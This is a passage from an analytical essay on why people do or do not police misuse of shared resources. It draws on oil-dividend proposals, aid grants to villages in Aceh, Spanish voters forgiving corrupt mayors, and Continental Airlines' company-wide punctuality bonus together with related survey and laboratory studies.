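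The proposal has to work in other ways. The minister can no longer steal the $800 million that people keep, unless he takes it from the payments. A citizen who receives $200 can also work out roughly how much oil money the country has. She may resent the theft of $120 that has been in her own hands more than the theft of royalties she never saw. That greater resentment depends on a sense of ownership, which laboratory games have detected but which has rarely led to action that requires personal sacrifice outside the laboratory.

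If Sjursen is right that people demand more when they pay a tax out of money they have already received, the government should pay the full $200 and send collectors to get $120 back. But collecting the tax this way would cost much more than deducting it first. At $5 a person, it would cost $50 million, nearly as much as the minister stole.

Alaska tests only half of the proposal, because the state pays the dividend but has no personal income tax to take any of it back. Residents owe federal income tax on the dividend, but that tax gives them no additional stake in how Alaska spends its budget.

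### Ghosts, favourites and neglected schools

A government that can't keep honest accounts for a road may not be able to keep an honest list of 10 million recipients. Suppose officials add 500,000 invented names and divide the same $2 billion among everyone on the list. Each payment falls from $200 to about $190, and the officials collect roughly $95 million. A real recipient loses less than $10, which she might blame on the price of oil. If the government has promised exactly $200 and the treasury covers the extra names, her payment doesn't change, so she has no loss to notice.

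Removing a real person from the list would be much riskier for the officials. She would lose the whole $200, notice at once, and be able to demand her money without having to share it. Individual payments therefore give people a good reason to report that their own money is missing but hardly any reason to report a stranger's false claim, so an outside auditor would still have to check the list.

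Officials who control the payments could also pay their supporters promptly and leave opponents waiting, or a local strongman could demand part of everyone's payment. In either case, a victim knows what she has lost, so monitoring is easy, but she may be afraid to complain or have nobody to complain to.

Another objection is that voters will guard the payment and neglect public services. For example, KTOO reported that Dunleavy's proposal for 2026, a dividend of about $3,600, would have required more than $1.5 billion from the state's main reserve, about half of its savings. Some lawmakers thought this unwise while oil prices were low, and others wanted the money for schools. Everyone can compare a $3,600 dividend with a $1,000 one, but a parent may need years to discover that a school has got worse, and may not know why.

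The legislature refused, so a visible payment does not always win. It is also reasonable to prefer cash when officials waste most of the budget. If only 40 cents of every dollar reaches the schools, a family may well be better off taking the dollar in cash. But the cash only makes bad government easier for that family to live with, and gives them no reason to improve it.

Getting the scheme adopted is also a problem. Officials who profit from oil revenue have little reason to give it away, so the governments that most need to make direct payments are probably the least likely to introduce them.

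### Grants to villages in Aceh

Villages sometimes divide public money among households without any national scheme. Paler studied this in Aceh, the Indonesian province where separatists fought the government for nearly 30 years. After a 2005 peace agreement, an aid programme gave more than 1,700 villages grants of about $6,000 to $17,000. It was meant mainly to help the civilians who had suffered most, and its rules barred former rebels from benefiting directly. Each village identified its victims, drew up projects and voted on them at an open meeting.

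The programme's designers strongly discouraged villages from dividing the money equally, because the shares would be too small to invest, but villages often did it anyway. Of the 377 civilians in Paler's summary figures, 48 per cent said their village had approved equal division, and only 10 per cent said it had approved public goods. Despite the rules, 59 per cent of the former rebels had received something, about $65 each on average, which was as much as the civilians had received.

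The size of a grant depended on how badly the fighting had affected the area and on the village's population. The table gives the amounts in millions of rupiah, and a million was worth about $100.

| Effect of the conflict | Fewer than 300 people | 300 to 699 people | 700 people or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 120 | 150 | 170 |
| Medium | 80 | 100 | 120 |
| Low | 60 | 70 | 80 |

These steps allow a comparison known as a regression discontinuity. In a badly affected area, a village of 299 people received 120 million rupiah and a village of 300 received 150 million. One more inhabitant should make no other difference, so if the two villages fare differently, the larger grant is the likely cause. Paler took villages within 200 inhabitants of the cutoff, fitted separate curves to the results below and above it, and measured the gap between the curves at the cutoff. She had survey data from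 212 villages, but only the cutoff at 300 had enough villages nearby to analyze separately. She also ran an analysis that combined it with the cutoff at 700 in the same areas.

Paler expected larger grants to cause trouble in villages where the rebels had been strong but most residents had not supported them, called "contested villages" here. The next table shows the estimated effect of a larger grant in contested villages and in other villages. An asterisk marks an estimate that isn't significant at the usual level.

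| Outcome | Contested villages, cutoff at 300 | Other villages, cutoff at 300 | Contested villages, both cutoffs | Other villages, both cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village divided the money equally | +29 points* | −56 points | +14 points* | +17 points* |
| Civilians thought former rebels benefited too much | +52 points | −52 points | +52 points | −32 points |
| Civilians reported corruption | +12 points* | −25 points | +12 points* | −32 points |
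| Cash received by civilian households | +$100 | −$120 | +$87 | −$26* |
| Value of civilian households' assets | +$627* | −$759* | +$816 | −$410* |
| Civilians would trust a former rebel with their children | +23 points | −25 points | +24 points | +2 points* |

In contested villages, larger grants seem to have led to more complaints that former rebels had taken too much. Civilians there apparently also did better and came to trust the former rebels more. Paler suggests that former rebels may have pressed for equal division, which would have pleased households that could not claim to be among the worst affected.

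The evidence for that explanation is weak. At the first cutoff, the effect of grant size on equal division differed sharply between contested villages and the others, but mostly because larger grants made equal division less common in the others. The increase in equal division in contested villages could easily be due to chance, and the difference between the two groups disappeared when Paler combined the cutoffs.

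Some of the other estimates are too large to take literally, though the direction of the effects may be right. The higher grant at the first cutoff was worth about $56 more per household, yet the estimated rise in the assets of civilian households in contested villages was more than ten times that amount. In the other villages, a larger grant supposedly cut the cash that households received by $120, although the average in the summary figures was only $64. Even with both cutoffs combined, there were only 26 contested villages, and curves fitted to so few can be very unreliable at the point where Paler measured the gap.

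Across all the villages near the cutoffs, larger grants did not clearly improve any of Paler's eight measures of welfare. They increased the share of civilians who said that former rebels and other villagers were divided, by 12 percentage points at the first cutoff and 8 with both cutoffs combined. An earlier evaluation, *Community-Based Reintegration in Aceh* (Barron, Humphreys and colleagues, 2009), compared villages with and without the programme. Paler reports that it found the programme made civilians less willing to accept former rebels.

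Dividing aid equally can itself be a misuse that benefits much of the group. A household that had suffered little in the war gained when its village ignored the victims' priority, so it had a reason not to report this to the programme. Paler found no sign that victims in contested villages lost out, but those estimates rest on the same small number of villages. She did not measure whether people inspected accounts or challenged officials, so her results can't show that personal payments made anyone more watchful. Dividing the money may prevent theft more directly, because once each household has its cash, no committee holds a budget to steal from, though this also leaves the village no money for shared projects such as a road.

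Paler later developed the study with Strauss-Kahn and Kocak, and the new version appears in Strauss-Kahn's dissertation, *Outside In* (2019). They distinguish the victims from the village elite and the people whom the programme excluded. They argue that where the elite and the excluded group are rivals, each would rather the victims get the money than the other group. This could explain why civilians did better in contested villages, and Paler's earlier analysis found tentative evidence that in the other villages, larger grants favoured people with connections to village leaders. If the argument is right, rivalry can motivate oversight even where each person's share of the money is tiny, because a village head who wants to keep the grant from his rival will watch him closely whether the village has 300 people or 3,000.

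## Spanish mayors: voters who share in the proceeds

Some households in Aceh gained when their village ignored the aid programme's rules. During the Spanish housing boom of the early 2000s, a mayor who broke planning law could benefit much of his town. Residents who shared in the gains had a reason to keep a corrupt mayor, even if they could easily monitor him or vote him out.

### How a crooked planning decision paid a town

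Spanish town councils draw up the plans that determine where developers may build. Farmland is worth far more when flats can be built on it, so a developer can afford to pay a mayor a large bribe to reclassify it or to issue a permit that the plan forbids. Rising house prices increased the temptation. *Housing bubbles and land planning corruption* reports that real prices in Spain rose by 25.5 per cent between 2003 and 2009.

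The developer and the mayor had to share the gain. The farmer sold his grove at a good price, and the developer hired bricklayers and electricians, who ate lunch in the local bars. The council also collected money from construction. *Housing Booms and Busts and Local Fiscal Policy* (Solé-Ollé and Viladecans-Marsal, 2017) found that Spanish local governments saved only a small share of the extra revenue from the boom. They spent most of it, mainly on running costs, and used some to cut taxes, so a pensioner with no connection to construction could benefit too. Councils saved least where voters were poorly informed and elections were close.

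Seseña, a small town in La Mancha, gained an estate of apartment blocks meant for up to 40,000 people. Its mayor, Manuel Fuentes, said in the Mail & Guardian, "Voters assume that everybody takes a cut." He said they hoped only that the politicians would also do something for the town.

Unlike the households in the cooperative's insurance fraud, residents of a real town don't all gain equally, and a mayor needs the support of only enough of them to win an election. Suppose an illegal estate brings 3,000 of a town's 5,000 voters 500 euros each in wages, trade and lower taxes. It costs the other 2,000 an average of 1,500 euros each, because their wells run low and their houses lose their views. The town as a whole is 1.5 million euros worse off, but 60 per cent of its voters are better off and may well re-elect the mayor.

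Some of the harm also comes after the elections. In Marbella, on the south coast, rumours of corruption went back at least 15 years, to when the construction magnate Jesús Gil became mayor, and voters re-elected him twice. By the time European Sources Online's *Spain and corruption. Costalot* described the town, about 37 per cent of its 80,000 houses and apartments had uncertain legal status, and their owners, many of them northern Europeans, worried that their homes might be bulldozed.

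### The local elections of 2011

Fernández-Vázquez, Barberá and Rivero (2015), in *Rooting Out Corruption or Rooting for Corruption?*, used the boom to test whether voters forgive corruption that benefits them. Many mayors had been accused of corruption during the boom, and their towns held elections in 2011. The researchers sorted the scandals by their effect on the town's welfare. Chicago Policy Review's *Why Do People Forgive Corrupt Politicians?* (2021) gives examples of each type: fraud and embezzlement, which take money from residents, and irregular building permits, which can bring them jobs and customers.

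Mayors whose corruption brought the community no benefit lost an average of 4.2 per cent of votes, while those whose corruption brought residents income lost none, according to *The corruption that the electorate forgives* (2026), an article in the Catalan newspaper Ara. It is unclear from the article whether the loss was 4.2 per cent of a mayor's votes or 4.2 percentage points. A mayor who previously had 45 per cent of the vote would fall to about 43 per cent in the first case and about 41 per cent in the second.

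Either result would be a mild punishment, but voters elsewhere are not much harsher. Chicago Policy Review cites research in which scandals reduced support for members of the United States Congress by 5 to 10 per cent, and for British members of parliament by about 1.5 percentage points.

Free-riding is a poor explanation for the difference between the two kinds of mayor. A voter already in the polling booth needs no more effort to vote against a mayor who embezzled than against one who sold permits. Newspapers had done much of the monitoring in both cases, and each resident's share of an embezzled sum is also small. If voters punished only the embezzlers, something other than the effort of oversight must explain it. Fernández-Vázquez and colleagues conclude that the explanation is compensation.

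### Were the scandals otherwise alike?

Scandals were not randomly assigned to towns, and permit scandals may differ from embezzlement in ways that matter to voters, such as how serious and well publicised they were. Costas-Pérez, Solé-Ollé and Sorribas-Navarro (2012), in *Corruption scandals, voter information, and accountability*, found that Spanish incumbents lost up to 14 per cent of the vote when they faced corruption charges and the press covered the case extensively. They lost nothing when a court dismissed the case or when a complaint led to no further action.

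The same pattern could arise from these figures even if residents gained nothing from illegal permits. Suppose three in ten embezzlement scandals led to charges and heavy coverage, and the mayor's vote fell by 14 per cent in those cases but not at all in the other seven. The average loss would be 4.2 per cent. If permit scandals never got beyond a complaint to the courts, their average loss would be zero. These proportions are invented, and embezzlement may not lead to charges more often than illegal permits do. But a convincing comparison has to match scandals that went equally far in court and received similar coverage.

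The classification is also a judgement about scandals rather than a measurement of what anybody received. Fernández-Vázquez and colleagues cite one press report about an alleged plot to loot the public coffers of El Ejido, which sounds like a loss to residents. Another says that a court had summoned the mayor of Pastrana on suspicion of *prevaricación*, the offence of knowingly making an unlawful official decision. The name of that offence doesn't show who gained. Researchers have to decide that from the details of each case, and they might disagree.

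Even a perfect classification would describe whole towns rather than individual voters. If voters forgive corruption because it compensates them, a bricklayer who got two years' work on an illegal estate should be more forgiving than a retired teacher on the same street. Town-wide results can't show whether he was. The teacher might have been just as forgiving because she liked the new sports hall, or because she considers an illegal permit less shameful than theft, whoever gains from it.

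Timing also complicates the comparison, because by 2011 the boom was over, construction workers had lost their jobs and councils had lost revenue. A mayor who had overseen a lot of building might have been unpopular for that reason alone, and the comparison would then understate how much voters forgave. But he might also have kept the goodwill he had earned from years of honest growth, which would make voters look more forgiving of the corruption than they were.

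Evidence from an earlier election suggests that planning scandals do lose mayors some support. Corruption connected with building was one of the main issues in the local elections of 2007, when the boom was near its height. Jiménez Sánchez (2007) found that 70 per cent of the mayors under suspicion won again, but also that 70 per cent lost support compared with the previous election. Some of them would have lost support anyway, as mayors often do after a few years in office. Still, Costas-Pérez and colleagues, whose data included news of bribes for changes to land-use plans, also found that scandals reduced incumbents' share of the vote. Voters seem to have kept many of these mayors in office without completely forgiving them.

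Fuentes's remark about Seseña suggests another explanation. If voters already assume that everybody takes a cut, they learn nothing new from a scandal. Arias, Larreguy and Querubín (2022) tested this idea in Mexico by informing voters about mayors' misuse of public money before municipal elections. Incumbents gained votes where people had thought poorly of them and where the audit reports were better than people had feared. This could explain the Spanish pattern if voters expected mayors to sell permits but not to steal from the treasury.

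A Spanish survey experiment by Jordi Muñoz, Eva Anduiza and Aina Gallego tested whether people tolerate corruption because they think all politicians are corrupt, because they suspect the accusation is a smear, or because the mayor's achievements make up for it. According to Chicago Policy Review, more than 1,000 people read about municipal corruption in different circumstances and said how likely they would be to vote for the mayor. The mayor's achievements mattered most. A good record in office made people 14 percentage points more likely to vote for a corrupt mayor. But a corrupt mayor can still run a town well, so voters who value the mayor's record may not be sharing in the proceeds of the corruption.

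### A flood and an illegal contract

*Too Crooked to be Good?* (2024), by Breitenstein and Hernández, reports an experiment in which a mayor's illegal act itself benefits the town. They surveyed 1,200 people in Spain online in December 2018. Everyone read that torrential rain had wrecked a city's sewers, causing residents severe problems. The law required the council to invite competing bids for the repairs, which would delay them. Hiring an experienced company directly would be faster but illegal.

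The researchers randomly varied what the mayor did next. The mayor always belonged to the respondent's preferred party, so that nobody could use corruption as a pretext for punishing the opposing party. Respondents then rated how likely they would be to vote for the mayor, from 0 (never) to 10 (certainly).

| What the mayor did | Average likelihood of a vote | Share who considered the mayor trustworthy |
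|---|---|---|
| Invited bids and accepted the delay | 7.1 | about 85% |
| Hired a company illegally and got faster repairs | 6.18 | about 64% |
| Did the same, but the company had contributed to the party's campaign | 4.75 | 43% |

Respondents preferred the lawful mayor even though the sewers stayed broken longer. The mayor lost 0.92 points for breaking the law for the city's sake, and a further 1.43 points when the company had also helped to pay for the party's campaign, although the city got the same repairs. Respondents were fairly tolerant of illegality when the mayor apparently gained nothing from it, but much less tolerant when the mayor's party benefited.

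Breitenstein and Hernández think that trust explains much of this. A mayor who breaks the law once may do so again, perhaps next time only for his own benefit. In their analysis, lower trust accounted for 47 per cent of the gap between the lawful mayor and the one who broke the law without gaining from it, and 36 per cent of the further gap between that mayor and the corrupt one. Efficiency mattered less. Respondents thought the mayor who broke the law for the city's sake was the most efficient of the three, but they rated the corrupt mayor no more efficient than the lawful one, even though the corrupt mayor had the sewers repaired sooner.

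The evidence about trust is weaker than the evidence about votes. Respondents rated the mayor's trustworthiness after saying how they would vote, so some may have called the mayor untrustworthy to justify an answer they had already given. The researchers randomized what the mayor did but couldn't randomize whether respondents trusted him. They controlled for factors such as education, ideology and interest in politics. When they relaxed their assumptions, the result for trust held up reasonably well, but the result for efficiency did not.

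The experiment also has no mayor who breaks the law without benefiting the city, so it can't measure how much the faster repairs softened the punishment. A mayor who hired a friend's company and got nothing for the city might have scored 2. The results show that faster repairs didn't fully make up for the illegality, but they may have partly done so.

Klašnja, Lupu and Tucker (2021), which Breitenstein and Hernández cite, comes closer to measuring this softening. It found that people punished corruption less when they learned that it had brought construction jobs to the community. This is probably the best evidence for the compensation explanation, because the jobs come from the corruption itself and the comparison is between corrupt politicians. It also agrees with Yap's voucher experiments, in which people who had gained from an official's favouritism were less likely to demand a review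 than people who had lost. Neither result requires people to like corruption, since someone who would rather have an honest mayor can still prefer a corrupt mayor who brings jobs over one who doesn't.

### Why an election might be kinder than a survey

The election and survey results still differ somewhat. In the 2011 elections, mayors whose corruption brought in money apparently did as well as mayors with no scandal, but in the survey the corrupt mayor did far worse than the lawful one.

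Breitenstein and Hernández suggest that voters often don't know about the private gain. People can see an illegal estate, but the developer's payment to the mayor may come out years later, if ever. At election time, they may see a politician who broke the rules to get something built, and judge him about as leniently as respondents judged the mayor who hired the company for the city's sake.

Another possible explanation for the 2011 results, besides compensation, is that voters punish embezzlers more because they can see that an embezzler has enriched himself. An accusation of embezzlement is by definition an accusation of private gain, whereas a newspaper can report an illegal permit without knowing whether anyone paid for it. Separating the two explanations would require comparing permit scandals in which a bribe was public knowledge with those in which it wasn't. If voters still forgave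 mayors who were known to have taken bribes, compensation would be the more likely reason.

Survey respondents also lose nothing by rejecting a corrupt mayor, whereas a bricklayer who votes against his town's mayor may lose his next job if enough of his neighbours do the same. The survey didn't mention an opponent, but in a real election a voter who abandons her own party's mayor may help to elect somebody she likes even less. Breitenstein and Hernández acknowledge that people may be more forgiving when the benefits are real and the damage is not yet visible.

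In *The Electoral Consequences of Corruption*, De Vries and Solaz (2017) describe three steps voters must take to punish a corrupt politician: learn of the corruption, blame the politician for it and act on that judgement. Shared proceeds are most likely to interfere with the last step. A resident may know what the mayor did and say in a survey that it was wrong, but still vote for him because the town is doing well.

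### A mayor who chooses to share

So far the residents' gains have been a by-product of the corruption, but a politician can also hand them out deliberately. Shehaj (2021) argues that governments direct resources to particular constituencies to head off a backlash against corruption. The agent then shares in order to avoid punishment, and this may be cheap. A mayor who takes a bribe of 2 million euros in the town of 5,000 voters can spend 200 euros on each member of a bare majority, about half a million in total, and keep the remaining 1.5 million.

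Hilario Ramírez, a former mayor of San Blas in Mexico, admitted during his 2014 campaign that he had stolen "just a bit" from the treasury, but said he gave to the poor with one hand what he stole with the other. Chicago Policy Review reports that he won.

### Who would want to stop it

A levy to pay a watcher can overcome free-riding, but residents who gain from the misuse would vote it down. Paying them to attend council meetings would fill the hall with people who want the estate to go ahead. If they elected one of themselves to inspect the permits, they would have good reason to choose someone who wouldn't look closely. Publishing more information has the same limitation, because it helps only if the people who receive it want to act on it.

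A reward for exposing the misuse could still work where the proceeds are thinly spread, because no single person has much reason to protect it. In the cooperative's insurance fraud, a resident who checks the invoices gives up an evening worth 50 euros and an expected 1.20 euros of the proceeds, so the insurer could pay her anything above 51.20 euros to check them. But a bricklayer whose entire wage depends on an illegal estate would want far more, and anyone who reported the estate would have to go on living among the neighbours whose jobs she had ended.

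The money for oversight therefore has to come from people harmed by the misuse, or from a body that acts for them. An insurer can look after its own interests, but the people harmed by a planning fraud are harder to organise, and many of them have no vote in the town. They include the minority of residents who bear the damage, developers who didn't bribe anyone, and people who will buy the flats years later without knowing that the permits are invalid.

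The outside body may also have to impose the punishment. In Java, auditors could read their findings to a village meeting and leave voters to punish the village head, because the missing gravel had made the village poorer. Voters who have profited from an illegal estate may re-elect the mayor even after hearing a similar report. A court can fine or remove him without their consent. Charges may also change some voters' minds, since Costas-Pérez and colleagues found that incumbents lost the most votes when they faced charges that the press covered extensively.

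An outside body may still have a stake in the officials it oversees. Each Spanish town is under a regional government, and parties compete at both levels. Regional politicians may be lenient with a mayor from their own party because the mayor's success helps them too.

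## Company-wide bonuses: when a common share makes people watch one another

In Spain, voters who profited from a mayor's corruption had a reason to keep him. Employees who share in the profits of honest work have a reason to stop a colleague from shirking, because it costs them money. In 1995, an American airline offered the same small bonus to 35,000 people, and they seem to have worked harder. If only the size of each person's stake mattered, we would expect the staff of such a large company to leave it to somebody else to correct colleagues who shirk.

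### Sixty-five dollars a month

In 1994, Continental Airlines had the worst average punctuality ranking of the ten airlines that the US Department of Transportation compared. In February 1995, it began offering all hourly employees a bonus for every month in which it finished in the top five. Full-time employees each received $65, regardless of how hard they had worked. Aviation Week's *Continental* put the first month's payout at $2.3 million.

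Suppose the staff expected the month's punctual flights to fall anywhere within a range of 1,000 around the number needed for fifth place. One more punctual flight would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning the bonus. That chance would be worth $2,275 to the 35,000 employees together but only 6.5 cents to each. If the dozen people who handled the flight all agreed to hurry, they would gain 78 cents between them. Hiring more people would not shrink the $65, but it would reduce each person's influence on the ranking, so the stake was as diluted as in the pL/n model.

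*Firm-Wide Incentives and Mutual Monitoring at Continental Airlines* (Knez and Simester, 2001) nevertheless presents evidence that the bonus improved employees' performance. At about the same time, Continental also gave planes more time on the ground between flights and replaced or moved the senior manager at every airport. Knez and Simester therefore compared the change in performance at airports where workers could earn the bonus with the change at airports where they couldn't, as the working-paper version (2000) explains.

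A looser schedule or a new manager should have helped airports whether or not their workers were eligible for the bonus, so a larger improvement where workers were eligible is evidence that the bonus helped. The evidence is not conclusive, because Continental did not choose the eligible airports at random, and new managers may have achieved more at some airports than at others.

Knez and Simester's explanation is that employees worked in autonomous groups and monitored one another. People who prepare the same plane can easily see who is holding it up. A company of 35,000 people may therefore behave like many small groups, which Olson thought could succeed where one large group would fail.

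But this better explains why monitoring took little effort than why anybody acted on it. Telling a colleague to hurry is unpleasant, and by the calculation above it would earn the person only a few cents. The bonus may have made the rebuke easier to deliver, since a worker sounds less bossy when everybody's $65 is at stake. Or people may have resented a colleague who took the same bonus for less work.

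### Fourteen minutes late

The government's ranking counts a flight as late if it arrives at least 15 minutes behind schedule. Forbes, Lederman and Tombe (2011), in *Quality Disclosure and Gaming*, looked at how long planes took to get from the runway to the gate. During the first three years of Continental's bonus, planes that landed on course to be 15 to 16 minutes late took about 13 per cent less time than planes on course to be less than 10 minutes late. They also took less time than planes with much longer delays. TWA introduced a similar bonus in 1996, and its planes showed the same pattern, while those of airlines without a bonus did not.

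This is further evidence that a company-wide bonus can change what ordinary staff do. Airlines learn which flights are close to the cutoff only shortly before arrival, so the extra effort had to come from people on the spot. The new schedule and the new managers shouldn't have affected those flights in particular, but the company's emphasis on the official ranking might have.

Three other airlines introduced similar bonuses between 2003 and 2009 but paid them only for first place or, in some cases, second. By then the ranking included 17 to 20 airlines. In the first year, the staff of American Airlines and US Airways earned no bonuses and United's staff earned one, while Continental's had earned ten. Forbes and colleagues found no rush to beat the cutoff at the three later airlines, so a shared bonus seems to motivate people only if they have a realistic chance of earning it.

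Some of the time saved at Continental and TWA was real, but Forbes and colleagues also found evidence of misreporting. They suspect that staff at both airlines still recorded some planes' arrival times by hand. Someone who recorded a delay of 14 minutes instead of 15 helped every employee towards the bonus, so a colleague who noticed had a reason to keep quiet, like the residents who gained from the cooperative's insurance fraud. Nobody has shown that colleagues did notice, but a bonus that makes people watch for slow work can also discourage them from reporting false records.

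### What employees would do about a shirker

Freeman, Kruse and Blasi (2010), in *Worker Responses to Shirking under Shared Capitalism*, asked employees what they would do if they saw a colleague not working as hard or as well as he should. Respondents rated how likely they were to talk to him, tell a supervisor or do nothing. About 2,200 people answered in the 2002 and 2006 rounds of the General Social Survey, a national US survey, and another 38,000 in surveys of 14 companies that had profit sharing, employee share ownership or a similar scheme. Freeman and colleagues combined the answers into a scale of willingness to act, from 3 to 12.

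Employees with a larger stake in their company were only slightly more willing to act. Freeman and colleagues gave each employee points for taking part in such schemes and for the size of the stake. Each point was associated with a score on the willingness scale that was 0.07 to 0.12 higher in the national survey and 0.03 higher in the companies. An employee in one of the companies with five points, enough for the top group, would therefore score only about 0.14 higher than a colleague with none. Workplace size mattered much more. In the national survey, people in workplaces with fewer than ten employees scored 1.0 to 1.3 higher than people in workplaces with more than a thousand, after controls for other differences.

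The national survey also gives some support to the argument from diluted stakes. Each point for a stake in the company went with an increase of 0.28 in workplaces with fewer than ten employees, but in workplaces with 100 or more, the increase was too small to distinguish from zero.

A small profit share may even discourage people from acting. In the most detailed analysis of the 14 companies, eligibility for profit sharing lowered the score by 0.18, while a larger bonus raised it. The size of the estimates suggests that Freeman and colleagues measured the bonus as a fraction of base pay. If so, the two effects cancel out only when the bonus reaches about 30 per cent of pay. At the original rate of $65 a month, Continental's bonus came to at most $780 a year, far below 30 per cent of any full-time worker's pay. However, a simpler analysis that combined profit sharing with gain sharing found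 no such drop in the score. Under gain sharing, which can tie the bonus to a single department's results, even a small bonus went with slightly more willingness to act.

Freeman and colleagues suggest that people with a small profit share hold back from correcting shirkers because they fear resentment. Employees with larger stakes were more likely to say that a shirker would resent being corrected (45 per cent in the top group, 38 in the bottom), perhaps because the shirker would think they only wanted the money. This counts against the idea that a shared bonus makes a rebuke more acceptable. But when people had done something about a shirker, 45 per cent reported that other employees appreciated it, and 35 per cent that the shirker resented it.

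Only 8 per cent of employees said they might do nothing because a colleague would probably act, but 45 per cent said that dealing with shirkers was the supervisor's job. Both answers leave the work to somebody else, so free-riding may be more common than the first figure suggests. A stake in the company made less difference to people under close supervision. Villagers in Java may have reacted similarly to an expected audit.

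### One company, before and after

These comparisons do not show that sharing profits makes people act. Freeman and colleagues surveyed the 14 companies because they already had profit-sharing schemes, and companies whose staff get on well with one another and with their managers may be more likely to adopt such schemes. Most of the company results avoid this problem by comparing colleagues within the same firm, but the most committed employees may also buy the most shares.

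One company provided better evidence by introducing a new profit-sharing plan during the research. Freeman and colleagues surveyed its staff twice, six months apart.

| Employee's answer | Before the plan (273 people) | With the plan in place (428 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible for profit sharing | 58.6% | 87.9% |
| Likely to talk to the shirker | 42.1% | 54.5% |
| Likely to tell a supervisor | 64.3% | 68.1% |
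| Likely to do nothing | 34.1% | 33.7% |
| Would act because poor work lowers everyone's bonus or share value | 38.8% | 56.1% |

The changes in the first, second and last rows are statistically significant, and Freeman and colleagues found no other significant change in the survey. That makes it less likely that employees had become more cooperative for some unrelated reason. But the share who would do nothing barely changed, so the plan may mainly have encouraged people who would have done something anyway to speak to the shirker themselves.

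There was no comparison company, and because the surveys were anonymous, nobody could follow individual employees from one survey to the next. The answers also describe only what people said they would do, although they seem to have some value as evidence of what people actually do. In some of the companies, Freeman and colleagues asked people who had seen a colleague shirk for a long time what they had done about it. Of those who said they were very likely to talk to a shirker, 82 per cent said they had done so, compared with 6 per cent of those who said they were not at all likely to.

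### A reward for two

Experimenters can choose who shares a reward. Berg, Chen and Kantarcioglu (2013), in *The dynamics of costly information sharing, falsification and accuracy*, put 100 people into pairs and had each pair reconstruct a database with four entries. In the simpler version of the game, each player knew two entries and could send them to her partner for $1 apiece. She could also send false entries.

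Under the cooperative rule, both players received $12 if either of them got the database right. Under the tournament rule, the first to get it right received $24 and the other received nothing. Everyone played 16 rounds under each rule, with the same partner for all 16, and then repeated this in a version that gave them more information.

In the simpler version, players sent an average of 1.62 entries under the cooperative rule and 1.28 under the tournament rule. They also sent fewer false entries and got the database right more often under the cooperative rule.

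Players retaliated more strongly when they shared the reward. After a partner sent a false entry, players sent 0.43 fewer entries in the next round under the cooperative rule but only 0.02 fewer under the tournament rule (p = 0.012 for the difference). A player who held back an entry saved a dollar but made it less likely that her partner would win the bonus for both of them. Berg and colleagues argue that when a reward is shared, failure also hurts more people, so more people care when somebody misbehaves.

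Their evidence for this is narrower than their conclusion. Players reacted about equally under both rules to a partner who had merely sent less. Where players had more information, retaliation against false entries was not detectable under either rule, perhaps because false entries were so rare. Since the players were in pairs, a cheated player could not leave the punishment to anyone else. The experiment suggests that people can become more willing to punish when they share a loss, but it can't show whether this would still happen among 35,000 people.

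### Twice as many people to punish a free rider

In *Punishing free-riders*, Carpenter (2006) tested whether punishment weakens as groups grow. He put 735 students into groups of five or ten and reshuffled the groups after each of ten rounds. In every round, each student received 20 francs of laboratory money, chose how much to put into a common fund, and could then pay to punish others. The first point of punishment cost one franc and took away a tenth of the punished student's earnings for the round. Further points cost more, and ten points cost 30 francs.

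Groups of ten contributed at least as much as groups of five. Where students could see and punish at least half of the others, contributions in the larger groups rose to nearly 100 per cent by the end, while those in the smaller groups stayed near their starting level. After controlling for how much free-riding each student saw, Carpenter found that students in larger groups each spent slightly less on punishment. But free riders in those groups had more people who might punish them, which made up for the lower spending.

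Most of these comparisons did not dilute each member's stake. A franc in the common fund paid each member either 0.375 or 0.75 francs, whatever the size of the group, so doubling the group doubled the total benefit. Comparing groups of five that received 0.75 francs each with groups of ten that received 0.375 each does test dilution, because a contributed franc was worth 3.75 francs in total to either group. Carpenter's results give no sign that halving each member's share reduced contributions, as long as members could punish at least half of the group.

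Group size mattered less than what people could see. When each student could see and punish only one other person, punishment did not help. This may be a problem for large organisations, where most people see only a few of their colleagues. Continental's work groups would have avoided it if the people who could delay a flight mostly worked beside each other.

These results seem to conflict with the Zurich experiment, in which victims of theft acted less often in larger groups. But in Zurich one victim could recover the money for everybody, so a second volunteer would have wasted her effort, while Carpenter's students could add their punishments together. A gate crew is probably more like Carpenter's groups, because a latecomer who ignores one complaint may pay attention to five.

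The students also had little to gain from punishing, since they would probably be in a different group in the next round. Many evidently punished because they disliked free riders. Carpenter describes a model by Samuel Bowles and colleagues (2001) in which people with this motive become more willing to punish shirkers when the team owns what it produces. The financial calculation at Continental leaves this motive out. If some employees there shared it, a bonus worth a few cents in expected gains may have been enough to make them see a slow colleague as unfair to the rest of the crew.

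### Conditions that a housing cooperative lacks

People in these cases could see what others were doing with almost no effort. In the national survey, 49 per cent of respondents gave the highest possible rating for how easily they could tell whether their colleagues were working well. In the laboratory, the computer displayed what others had done. The residents of the 500 flats, by contrast, see their manager's work only in invoices that take an evening to check.

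Sanctions also took little effort or money, since a worker could say a few words at the gate and a student could spend a single franc. Colleagues usually meet again, so a rebuke may improve next week's work and earn the gratitude or approval of everyone nearby. This gives people a practical reason to speak up in addition to the emotional one. Repeated contact evidently isn't essential, though, since Carpenter's students punished people in constantly changing groups.

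Continental, like Berg and colleagues, paid a bonus only for reaching a definite target. An employee can easily explain to a slow colleague that one more late flight might cost everyone $65. Without the target, she would have to argue that his slowness reduces the year's profits by some unknown amount. A target works best when the result is close, because extra effort makes no difference to a bonus that is already safe or out of reach. A repairs fund has no such target, and an inflated invoice only makes the fund a little smaller.

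### When the shirker is the boss

All of this evidence is about peers, and an official or a manager is harder to correct. A manager who resents a rebuke can retaliate in ways a baggage handler can't, by changing someone's shifts, blocking a promotion or finding a reason to dismiss her. Employees also rely on managers to back them up when a colleague shirks. Among the employees who had seen a long-term shirker, 46 per cent had told a supervisor or manager, more than had spoken to the shirker. If the supervisor is the one misusing his power, employees have to go over his head or outside the company.

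In *Limiting the Leader*, Boosey, Isaac and Ramalingam (2022) studied four-member teams over 20 rounds. Each team's leader announced how much of the team's revenue she would take before the members shared the rest. She also chose whether to monitor them, which meant paying members in proportion to what they had invested rather than equally. When she claimed more than a fair amount, the others sharply cut their investment.

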